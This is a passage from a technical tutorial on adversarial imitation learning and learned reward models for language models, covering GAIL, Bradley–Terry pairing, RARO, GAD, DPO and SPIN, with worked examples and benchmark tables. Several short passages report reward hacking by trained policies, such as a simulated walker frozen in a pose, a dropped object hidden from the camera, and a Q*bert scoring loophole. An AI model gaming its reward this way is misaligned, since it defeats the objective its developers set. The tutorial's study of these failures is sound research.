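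This bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5. The resulting constant positive reward was enough to teach the policy to stay upright. Without any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

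Their repair, part of a method called discriminator-actor-critic, is to learn a reward for having finished. After an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator trains on it in both the expert's data and the learner's. If r_abs is its reward, the final step is worth

r(s_T, u_T) + γ r_abs/(1 − γ).

In the example with D at 0.5 everywhere, the absorbing state also earns 0.69 per step, so finishing in 10 steps and stalling forever both earn 69. If the expert finishes sooner than the learner, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data, so its reward rises. If the expert never falls, falling leads to a state with a low score.

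The formula was unstable in practice, so Kostrikov and colleagues let the reinforcement-learning algorithm estimate the value of the absorbing state from recorded transitions. On two robot-arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, GAIL's usual reward failed completely without the repair, whereas the full method learned quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the repair turns a finite task into an infinite one, and that engineers have to modify the environment to add the extra states.

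### Tokens, steps and whole answers

A language-model discriminator can give one score to the whole answer, as in the running example. This avoids directly rewarding length, but makes it harder for reinforcement learning to identify which of perhaps hundreds of tokens contributed to the score. Scoring each token gives more detailed feedback but brings back survival bias. At D = 0.5 for every token, the reward −log(1 − D) adds up to 69 over 100 tokens and 139 over 200.

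Token scores can also count the same difference repeatedly. Suppose the expert gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the learner gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. They differ only on the first token. The state includes all the earlier tokens, so the best discriminator's log-odds are 0.41 after each of the three. These add up to 1.22, although the log density ratio of the whole answer is only 0.41. Taking the change in log-odds from one token to the next fixes this and gives all the credit to the first token. A step-level classifier does the same for larger units, such as lines of a proof.

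*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model, which scores the intermediate reasoning as well as the result. The model scores every token, but its training loss uses the average over each solution, so longer solutions don't count for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems.

1. The learner writes four solutions per problem, and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong.
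2. The correct solutions join the demonstrations, and the wrong ones stay as learner samples.
3. The reward update raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, using the importance weights from guided cost learning.
4. The policy trains on the correctness mark plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward, depending on the model.

Although this looks like maximum likelihood, Wu and colleagues prove that the underlying objective has the same gradient as a cross-entropy loss with

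D = p̃/(p̃ + π), where p̃ = exp(r)/Z.

This discriminator treats the learner's probability π as known, so the reward only has to model the expert. The proof assumes samples from an equal mixture of expert and learner behaviour, but the algorithm weights only the learner's failures, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly for the algorithm.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The third row uses the same reinforcement-learning method as rePIRL but rewards only correctness.

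| Training | 3B model, maths | 3B model, coding | 4B model, maths | 4B model, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Correctness reward only | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

The learned reward helped in all four columns, most clearly in coding. It also works to some extent when the policy's reward leaves out the correctness mark. Wu and colleagues report that this version improved the 3B model by 13.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

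The 3B model's gain in mathematics is less convincing. Most of it comes from a set of 30 competition problems, of which the model solved three when trained with rePIRL and one when trained on correctness alone. The gain also depends on moving the learner's correct solutions into the expert class. Without that step, average accuracy fell to 31.7%, the same as training on correctness alone. Training with a smaller reward model, of 1.5 billion parameters, gave 31.8%. At least for this model, much of the benefit in mathematics may therefore come from teaching the classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones, and less from the contrast between expert and learner.

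## Fitting the reward on pairs of expert and learner answers

GAIL's discriminator judges one behaviour at a time. With language models, engineers more often give the reward model two answers to the same prompt, one from the expert and one from the learner, and train it to score the expert's higher. The usual loss comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparison. Their model turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

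P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the expert's answer y_E beats the learner's answer y_L,

−log σ(r(x, y_E) − r(x, y_L)),

averaged over the pairs. Developers of chat assistants use the same loss to learn from human preferences, where a person has read both answers and chosen one. Here nobody reads them, and the expert's answer wins automatically.

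### What the best score means

Let p be the expert's probability of an answer and q the learner's. Two different answers y and y′ meet with y on the expert's side with frequency p(y)q(y′), and the other way round with frequency p(y′)q(y). The best prediction that y is the expert's is therefore

p(y)q(y′) / (p(y)q(y′) + p(y′)q(y)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(y′)q(y) turns this into σ(log[p(y)/q(y)] − log[p(y′)/q(y′)]). The score that fits every pair at once is therefore the log density ratio, log[p(y)/q(y)], plus any constant. This log ratio is also the log-odds of GAIL's best discriminator.

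| Pair | First is the expert's | Second is the expert's | Chance that the first is the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.175 | 0.050 | 77.8% |
| b, c | 0.1375 | 0.0125 | 91.7% |
| a, c | 0.385 | 0.010 | 97.5% |

The expert gives a and the learner gives c with frequency 0.70 × 0.55, and the reverse happens with frequency 0.05 × 0.20, so the expert's answer is a in 97.5% of the pairs that contain both. The log density ratios of a and c give the same figure, since 1.25 and −2.40 differ by 3.65 and σ(3.65) is 97.5%. In 23% of all pairs, the expert and the learner give the same answer. The two scores then cancel, so these pairs have no effect on the reward model's training.

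*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the loss for any source of losing answers, not only the current learner. The score is then higher for answers that are more typical of the expert than of that source.

### Why the log-sigmoid replaces the linear gap

Maximising the plain reward gap pushes the scores in every pair apart with the same force, however large the gap already is. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the force is 1 − σ(d), where d is the expert answer's score minus the learner's. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the expert's answer leads by 2 and 0.007 when it leads by 5. When the learner's answer leads by 5, the force is 0.993, so training concentrates on pairs that the reward ranks in the wrong order.

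In the running example this gives finite scores. When a leads c by 3.65, the 38.5% of pairs that favour a each push to widen the gap with a force of 0.025, and the 1% that favour c each push back with a force of 0.975. The total force is equal in both directions, so the scores stop moving.

Real data may not contain the opposing pairs that limit how far the scores grow. The same two answers rarely appear again with the expert and learner roles swapped, because a prompt usually has one demonstration and a learner almost never repeats a long answer word for word. A flexible enough reward model can then score the expert's answer above the learner's in every training pair, and its scores keep growing, though more and more slowly. This growth is much less damaging under the log-sigmoid than under the linear gap, but an engineer still needs a held-out set of pairs to decide when to stop training.

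### What pairing by prompt controls for

If most demonstrations answer cooking questions and most learner samples answer programming questions, a classifier that scores single answers can separate them by topic without learning anything about quality. Pairing answers to the same prompt prevents this, because anything that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when they are subtracted.

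Using the same prompts for both sides also keeps a single-answer classifier from relying on prompt differences, provided the two sets are balanced. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) builds its data this way and adds leakage controls, which are classifiers that should do no better than chance if the prompts match. Pairing still helps when data are limited. Whether 300 words is long depends on the question, and pairing lets the reward model compare an answer with another one to the same question.

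Because of this cancellation, the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so scores from different prompts can't be compared. This does no harm under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, because GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Pairing also doesn't cancel differences between the answers themselves, such as length or formatting.

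### When the expert's answer isn't the better one

Zeng and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstration is always the preferred answer, which they consider reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. An occasional bad demonstration does little damage. In the running example, c beats a in 1% of pairs, but the other pairs outweigh these.

Systematic faults in the expert's answers are worse. Suppose the expert makes a certain arithmetic slip in 10% of answers and the learner makes it in 5%. The density ratio for the slip is 2, so it scores log 2, or 0.69, while answers without it score about −0.05. Training on this reward then leads the learner to make the slip more often. The premise that the expert's answers are better than the learner's also weakens as the learner improves, as it does for any label that only records who wrote an answer.

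The losing answer in each pair can also be one that is known to be bad. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applies a Bradley–Terry objective to recorded failures in hospital and tutoring data, and weights individual decisions by how much they seem to have mattered. The method beat its baselines on three clinical data sets and one from a tutoring system. An earlier method in the same dissertation did worse when it added imperfect demonstrations without ranking them by quality. Choosing losing answers this way requires outcome records, which most collections of expert answers lack.

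### A critic that compares answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025; ICML 2026) uses pairs without the Bradley–Terry loss. Its method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), gets the reward from a critic, a language model that reasons in words before giving a verdict.

In the simplest version, the critic takes a question and one answer and classifies the answer as the expert's or the learner's. The critic gets a reward of 1 when it is right, and the learner gets a reward of 1 when the critic classifies the learner's answer as the expert's. This works while the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart. Once the learner matches the expert, even the best critic does no better than chance, so each answer's reward is randomly 0 or 1. Policy training can't distinguish this noise from useful feedback, so it raises the probability of whichever answers happened to receive a 1.

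RARO's critic instead reads the expert's answer and the learner's answer side by side, and names one of them or declares a tie. On the two mathematical tasks, the rewards were:

| Verdict | Critic earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Learner's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is less than 55% sure of its choice does better by declaring a tie. When two answers are equally good, the learner then receives a steady reward of 0.6, whereas the first version would have given it 0 or 1 at random.

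RARO uses the same language model as both critic and policy, and mixes their outputs in each training batch. This saves memory, and each step took only 15% to 32% longer than in ordinary reinforcement learning with a correctness check. However, RARO needed more steps because the critic must be trained before its judgments are useful.

A replay buffer stores all the earlier pairs of answers and supplies half of the critic's training questions. Without it, the learner can exploit an error in the critic, stop when training corrects the error, and exploit it again once later training undoes the correction.

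### RARO's results

The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. RARO solved 54.4% of the puzzles, close to the 57.7% that reinforcement learning with an exact correctness check reached with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Much of RARO's accuracy depends on its token budget for reasoning. With 256 tokens it solved 33.1%, fewer than the supervised model's 40.7%, but with 4,096 tokens it solved 61.3%. The supervised model's accuracy didn't change with the budget.

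DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, is a harder test because checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, with prompts GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 also judged whether the learner's poem was better than the original. The table gives DeepMath accuracy and the poetry win rate, both in per cent, for three model sizes.

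| Training | Maths, 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Poetry, 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 7.8 | 17.2 | 25.0 |
| Correctness check | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

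The likelihood reward rewards the learner for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the learner's own policy. RARO outperformed it at every model size, and the lead grew as the models got larger. In mathematics, RARO scored 7 to 10 points lower than training with the correctness check.

The critic is also useful after training. When the 7B model generated 16 answers to each problem and the critic selected one by knockout tournament, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

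The poetry result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 was the only judge, the test set had only 256 poems, and the rewards of both critic and policy fluctuated during training. The 25% win rate against published poets may reflect GPT-5's tastes as much as the quality of the poems. Still, GPT-5 judged all the methods, and none of the others got above 7%.

Removing one component at a time from the 1.5B model on DeepMath gave these results:

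| Version | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Steady training |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% | Critic always declares a tie |
| Critic judges single answers | 36.9% | Learner's reward becomes much noisier |
| No tie option | 38.6% | – |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Critic's reward swings after about 300 steps, then it defaults to ties |
| Separate critic and policy | 39.4% | – |

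Removing either the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning lowers accuracy to the level of supervised fine-tuning. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the evidence for sharing one model is weak, and the evidence for the tie option isn't much stronger. The exact tie rewards seem to matter little, since validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% as the learner's tie reward ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 and the critic's from 0.52 to 0.60.

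In the full method, the critic came to label about 70% of pairs as ties. A tie is correct when the expert's and learner's final answers to a mathematics problem agree. But the trained model got only 41% of test problems right, so unless it did far better in training, the critic was also labelling many wrong answers as ties and giving the learner a reward of 0.6 for them. This may explain part of the remaining gap between this method and training with a correctness check.

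### Learning from a closed teacher

Pairs are also convenient when the expert is a commercial model that returns text but no probabilities. *SODA* (2026) calls fine-tuning on the teacher's text the dominant approach in this setting. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) proposes generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly. Its reward model is a copy of the learner with an extra output that gives the whole answer one score.

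1. For one pass over the data, fine-tune the learner on the teacher's answers, and train the reward model to prefer those answers to the learner's.
2. Sample eight learner answers to each prompt and pair all eight with the teacher's one answer.
3. Update the learner by GRPO, with the reward model's score as the reward.
4. Update the reward model on the same eight pairs, and return to step 2 for two more passes.

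The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote reference answers and scored each learner against them. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Learner | Score before | Supervised | GAD | Tokens, supervised | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
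| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD won in every row, and the 14B learner scored above its teacher. But the GAD learners wrote 13% to 33% more than the teacher, while the supervised learners wrote about as much as it did. The instructions to GPT-4o listed "level of detail" among the qualities to reward, so some of GAD's advantage may come from length. Human raters preferred GAD's answers to the supervised model's more than half the time in almost all comparisons, which suggests a real improvement, though people can favour longer answers too.

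Ye and colleagues also trained the 3B learner with a reward model that classified single answers by cross-entropy, as GAIL does, instead of comparing pairs. The learner's score on the main test fell from 48.9 to 47.9, and its average on three other sets of prompts fell from 47.9 to 46.4, barely above the supervised model's 46.2. This is the most direct evidence here that pairs are better than single answers, but it comes from one small model and has no error bars.

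The reward model also has to match the learner. Giving the 3B learner a 7B reward model lowered its main score to 47.8. Skipping the reward model's warm-up left the 7B learner at 49.0, no better than supervised fine-tuning. Freezing the reward model was worse still, with the learner starting to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. When the reward model was refitted during training, the learner stayed stable for thousands of steps.

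### Dropping the separate reward model

GAD keeps a second network as large as the learner and generates text throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for human preference data, avoids both. It makes the same substitution as Li and colleagues' cheaper variant, replacing each reward with β log(π/π_ref), because the remaining term cancels within a pair. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes

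−log σ(β log[π(y_E)/π_ref(y_E)] − β log[π(y_L)/π_ref(y_L)]).

Every term is a probability that the policy or the reference can calculate. An engineer generates the learner's answers once, then trains the policy as in supervised learning, without reinforcement learning.

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy is the best one for some reward, but the final loss doesn't enforce this. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the reference policy assigns 50% probability to each of the first two and zero to the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. Once the second answer's probability reaches zero, the DPO loss is at its minimum, even if most of the probability has gone to the third answer, which wasn't in the comparison. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't produce this result, because it never assigns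 probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference.

A milder version of the problem affects expert–learner pairs. Suppose a is the expert's answer in a single pair, c is the learner's, and β is 1. If training cuts the probability of a from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of c from 0.55 to 0.01, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.04, even though the expert's answer has become half as likely.

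*Escaping the Verifier* tried DPO on expert–learner pairs in three rounds, starting from the supervised model. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% and then 32.2%. On DeepMath, the 7B model scored 36.9% after its best round, below the 44.2% it scored with no training. This isn't quite a fair test of the loss, because the demonstrations contained no reasoning. DPO therefore taught the model to prefer answers without any, whereas RARO left the learner free to reason. Supervised fine-tuning, which also trained on answers without reasoning, made the 7B model worse too.

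### One round of self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turns this loss into a repeated procedure called SPIN. The reference in each round is the learner from the end of the previous round, so an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference.

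1. Save a fixed copy of the current learner.
2. Have the copy answer every prompt in the demonstration set, and pair each answer with the expert's.
3. Start the new policy from the same weights. Both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69.
4. Train the new policy on the loss, which raises the demonstration's probability relative to the copy's answer.
5. Make the new policy the current learner and return to step 1.

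We can calculate where step 4 would end with unlimited data. The best score is the log density ratio, and here the score is β log(π_new/π_old). Setting them equal, up to a constant, gives

π_new ∝ π_old × (p/π_old)^(1/β),

where p is the expert's probability. With β at 2, the running example's three answers get weights of 0.20 × √3.5 = 0.374, 0.25 and 0.55 × √(1/11) = 0.166. Dividing by their sum, 0.79, gives the second row of the table.

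| Policy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting learner | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| One round, β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Two rounds, β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| One round, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One round, β = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

A single round with β = 1 reproduces the expert, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.03 on a pair where the expert answers a and the learner answers c.

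Each full round multiplies the error in the log-probabilities by 1 − 1/β, so values of β below 1 overshoot. At 0.5 the factor is −1, and the learner would swing between the last row and the first forever. Below 0.5 the swings would grow. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their related method, and the DPO runs in *Escaping the Verifier* used the same value. At that setting, repeated rounds can settle only if training stops well before each round's minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that, given a suitable β, the process can come to rest only when the learner matches the expert, but this doesn't guarantee that it gets there. They advise raising β as the learner approaches the expert.

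Their experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of conversations generated by OpenAI models. SPIN reused 50,000 of those prompts. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66 points in the first and 1.32 in the second. Further supervised training on the same data added less than a point. By the second round, SPIN had also outscored a version of the model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. Training longer within the first round didn't match the gain from a second round, so the fresh samples seem to matter. SPIN gained only about 1.5 points in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the set-up.

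### What an explicit reward adds

The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues uses UltraChat to compare SPIN with a separate reward model that is refitted repeatedly. The average MT-Bench scores appeared in the discussion of maximum likelihood, and the scores for each turn of the conversation add some detail.

| Training | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
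| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Explicit reward, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Explicit reward, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, the two methods are level on the first turn, and the explicit reward is ahead only on the follow-up question. With 80 conversations and one run of each, that difference is small given that the explicit reward needs a second network and a reinforcement-learning loop. The difference is much clearer after the second round, because SPIN falls well below the supervised model. This drop isn't inevitable, since SPIN rose from 5.94 to 6.78 on the same benchmark over several rounds in runs by Chen and colleagues. They added each round's generated answers to those from the round before, which may have steadied training. The supervised row is only the starting model, so the table doesn't show what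 more supervised training would have achieved.

SPIN also doesn't produce a good reward model. Its log-ratio can serve as one, but in the same tutorial it was less accurate than the explicit reward at picking the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. In a related experiment, which trained on human-style preference data labelled by GPT-4, DPO's log-ratio averaged 51.2% on that test and a separate Bradley–Terry reward model averaged 71.2%. SPIN is the better choice for one round of improvement with little compute, but an engineer who wants several rounds, or a score to use on new answers, has good reason to train the separate model.

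## Choosing which learner behaviour to compare with

With either GAIL's cross-entropy or the Bradley–Terry loss, the best score for a behaviour is log(p/q), where p is how often the expert produces it and q is how often it appears in the samples that the demonstrations are compared with. Changing the source of those samples therefore changes the reward, even if the demonstrations stay the same.

Suppose the learner in the running example has trained too long on its first reward and now gives *a* 85% of the time, *b* 10% and *c* 5%. The table shows the best scores for four sources of comparison samples.

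| Comparison samples | Frequency of a, b, c | Scores of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Starting learner | 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 | 1.25, 0, −2.40 |
| Current learner | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | −0.19, 0.92, 0 |
| Half starting, half current | 0.525, 0.175, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.36, −1.79 |
| Random policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.74, −0.29, −1.90 |

Comparing with the starting learner still favours a, even though the learner now overuses it. Only samples from the current learner give b a clearly higher score than a, which is the correction required here. The mixture scores b barely above a but still penalises c heavily. The random policy gives b a negative score, although the learner should choose b more often.

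### Behaviour that neither side contains

If neither the expert nor the learner ever gives a fourth answer, d, no training example directly constrains the score the network assigns to it. If that score happens to be high, policy training may find d.

Xu and Denil observed this with reward models trained on states whose true rewards were known. A simulated walker earned a high predicted reward by holding a walking pose without moving. A robot arm dropped the object it was meant to lift, but the predicted reward stayed high because the gripper was out of the camera's view. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped the walker at first, but performance later fell because none of the models was reliable in the new states. *EvIL* (2024) uses a similar defence, averaging several reward models, each trained on a different policy's behaviour.

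Refitting the reward on fresh samples from the learner addresses the problem more directly. Once the learner starts producing d, d appears among the learner's samples and the refitted reward gives it a lower score.

### The initial policy

Sampling the learner once, before training, and fitting the reward once takes the least compute. The resulting reward can depend on any difference between the expert's answers and the starting model's, including traces of who wrote them. Demonstrations for language models often come from people or from a stronger model, whose word choices and formatting may have little to do with quality.

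In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) avoid this by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward comparison. They fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations, then train the reward model to score the fine-tuned model's answers above the initial model's. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so differences due to authorship should be smaller. They also tried using the demonstrations as positive examples, with answers from either the initial or the fine-tuned model as negatives. They expected the fine-tuned model to be the worse source of negatives because its answers are already close to the demonstrations in quality, so the reward model would learn mostly stylistic differences.

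They tested each reward by generating several answers with the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest score. The demonstrations came from GPT-4, and the learners were GPT-2 for a harmlessness task and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for a helpfulness task. The reward learned by comparing the two versions of the learner did best of the three. GPT-4 judged the results. Answers selected with this reward beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers 67.7% of the time on harmlessness and lost 17.6% of the time. On helpfulness, they won 93.2% of the time and lost 2.9%. Against answers selected with a reward trained on human preferences, they won 42.2% of the time and lost 22.7% on harmlessness, but won 31.8% and lost 38.3% on helpfulness.

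This reward measures the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. If fine-tuning moves the running example's learner only halfway, to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, the scores are 0.81, 0 and −0.61, still in the right order. But the reward doesn't capture anything in the demonstrations that fine-tuning failed to teach, and it will give higher scores to any bad habit that fine-tuning introduced. Sun and van der Schaar used it only to select answers, so their results don't show what happens when a policy trains on it.

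### The current policy and stored samples

Samples from the current policy show how the learner differs from the expert now. Reinforcement learning generates these samples anyway, so the extra work is mostly training the reward model throughout. The comparison is less useful when the learner is far from the expert. In the GAD experiments by Ye and colleagues, the 7B learner scored 49.7 without initial fine-tuning on the expert's answers and 50.8 with it. They attribute the lower score to the reward model distinguishing the expert's answers from the learner's too easily.

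Using only current samples also removes old mistakes from the comparison, which is why RARO has a replay buffer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a learner that first invents facts and then, after an update, refuses to answer. Fresh samples then contain refusals but hardly any invented facts, so training does little to keep the score for invented facts low.

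The paper's remedy is to store 4,096 recent comparisons, about 16 training steps' worth, and to draw half of each reward-model batch from them. The stored comparisons replace fresh ones, so the reward model does no extra training, and the policy still trains only on fresh answers. With GPT-5-Chat as the expert, this change improved on GAD in all 24 combinations of two learners, four prompt sets and three judges, with an average gain of 1.0 to 2.0 points. These results are far from 24 independent confirmations because they share prompts and grading instructions. In one run of 748 updates, the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% once, compared with six times under ordinary GAD.

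Using older samples makes the reward steadier but less accurate about the learner's current behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues train GAIL's discriminator on everything the learner has done, so the learner needs much less practice. Importance weights could correct for the age of the samples, but they are hard to estimate, and the method worked well without them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) argues that the unweighted method compares the expert with an even mixture of all past policies, so it isn't guaranteed to succeed when the current policy is far from that mixture.

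This can fail in the running example. If half the comparison always comes from the starting learner, c makes up at least 27.5% of it. The expert gives c 5% of the time, so the score of c can't rise above log(0.05/0.275), or −1.70, even if the learner never gives c. So no policy can make this reward flat. Keeping only recent samples avoids the problem, because the starting learner's samples eventually drop out of the store. *EvIL* instead keeps every past trajectory, so that the reward model doesn't lose what it learned from earlier policies.

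### A policy made worse on purpose

A random policy needs no training and covers behaviour that neither the expert nor the learner would try. But most of its mistakes are crude, so training may never require the reward to distinguish a competent attempt from an excellent one. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX) to fill in the range between good and random behaviour.

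1. Train a policy to clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. Label every run with less noise as better than every run with more.
4. Fit a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, using each run's total reward as its score.
5. Freeze the reward and train a new policy on it.

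The reward model learns which features disappear and which become more common as noise increases. If that pattern continues beyond the demonstrations, the new policy can do better than the demonstrator. In the running example, a perfect clone with ε at 0.5 gives a, b and c with probabilities of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. Noise makes both b and c more common, so D-REX would teach the learner always to answer a. That is an improvement if b and c are the expert's mistakes, but it loses useful variety if they are good answers.

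Brown and colleagues used mediocre demonstrations from partly trained agents. The table gives scores on four of their nine tasks, two simulated robot tasks and two Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |

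D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. Each learned policy's score comes from the best of three training runs, which overstates its typical performance. On the game Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,544, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, but only by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

The method assumes that behaviour gets steadily worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues found this roughly true on their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may not hold in more complex ones, and that a fixed reward may mislead a policy in states the demonstrations never reached. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that a policy that moves backwards can score lower than one that acts randomly, and looks for more systematic ways of degrading a policy.

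The ranking also leaves out how much worse each noise level is. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates the relationship between noise and performance from data, and its method did 87.5% better than D-REX on average over three robot tasks. However, *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites a later study of the 2020 method that attributes most of the improvement to the simple rule that more noise is worse, so the exact shape of the relationship may not matter much.

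### Recorded failures

Recorded failures are the only one of these sources in which every sample is known to be bad. The reward can therefore be trained to penalise what went wrong without penalising the learner's good attempts. But this requires outcome records, like those in Islam's hospital and tutoring data. These records cover only past failures, so a learner that fails in a new way may still get a high score.

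Xu and Denil derive a loss that combines demonstrations, known failures and unlabelled learner samples, but they leave testing it to future work. The combination is attractive because a few confirmed failures could set the low end of the reward scale while fresh samples reflect the learner's current behaviour.

### When the learner's samples are good

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) addresses false negatives, which are good learner samples still labelled "not from the expert".

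The remedy mentioned in the first section, treating the learner's samples as unlabelled, is called positive-unlabelled learning. Let η be the proportion of successes among those samples, and let D be the classifier's estimated probability of success. If the learner's successes look like the demonstrations, then, for any loss,

learner average = η × demonstration average + (1 − η) × failure average.

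Rearranging this gives the failures' share of the loss without labelling a single failure. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* uses it to write the whole loss as

η × (average of −log D over demonstrations) + (average of −log(1 − D) over learner samples) − η × (average of −log(1 − D) over demonstrations).

The last term removes the penalty that the successes among the learner's samples would otherwise receive.

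With unlimited data, the best D for a behaviour is ηp/q, as long as this is below 1. With η at 0.2, the starting learner's answers a, b and c get 0.70, 0.20 and 0.02. The ordinary classifier gave them 0.78, 0.50 and 0.08, which puts them in the same order because both values increase with p/q. The correction therefore doesn't change which answers get a higher reward when data are unlimited. It helps when data are limited, because a neural network can then memorise which side each example came from.

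The calculation also shows how strong the assumption is. If b is always a correct answer, all 25 copies of b in a hundred learner samples are successes, but the formula counts only 5. Setting η to 0.5 would imply 35 successful copies of a in a sample that contains only 20. The estimated loss on failures can then be negative, which is impossible for a real average of this loss. Xu and Denil use a version of the method that reverses that part of the update when the estimate is clearly negative, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

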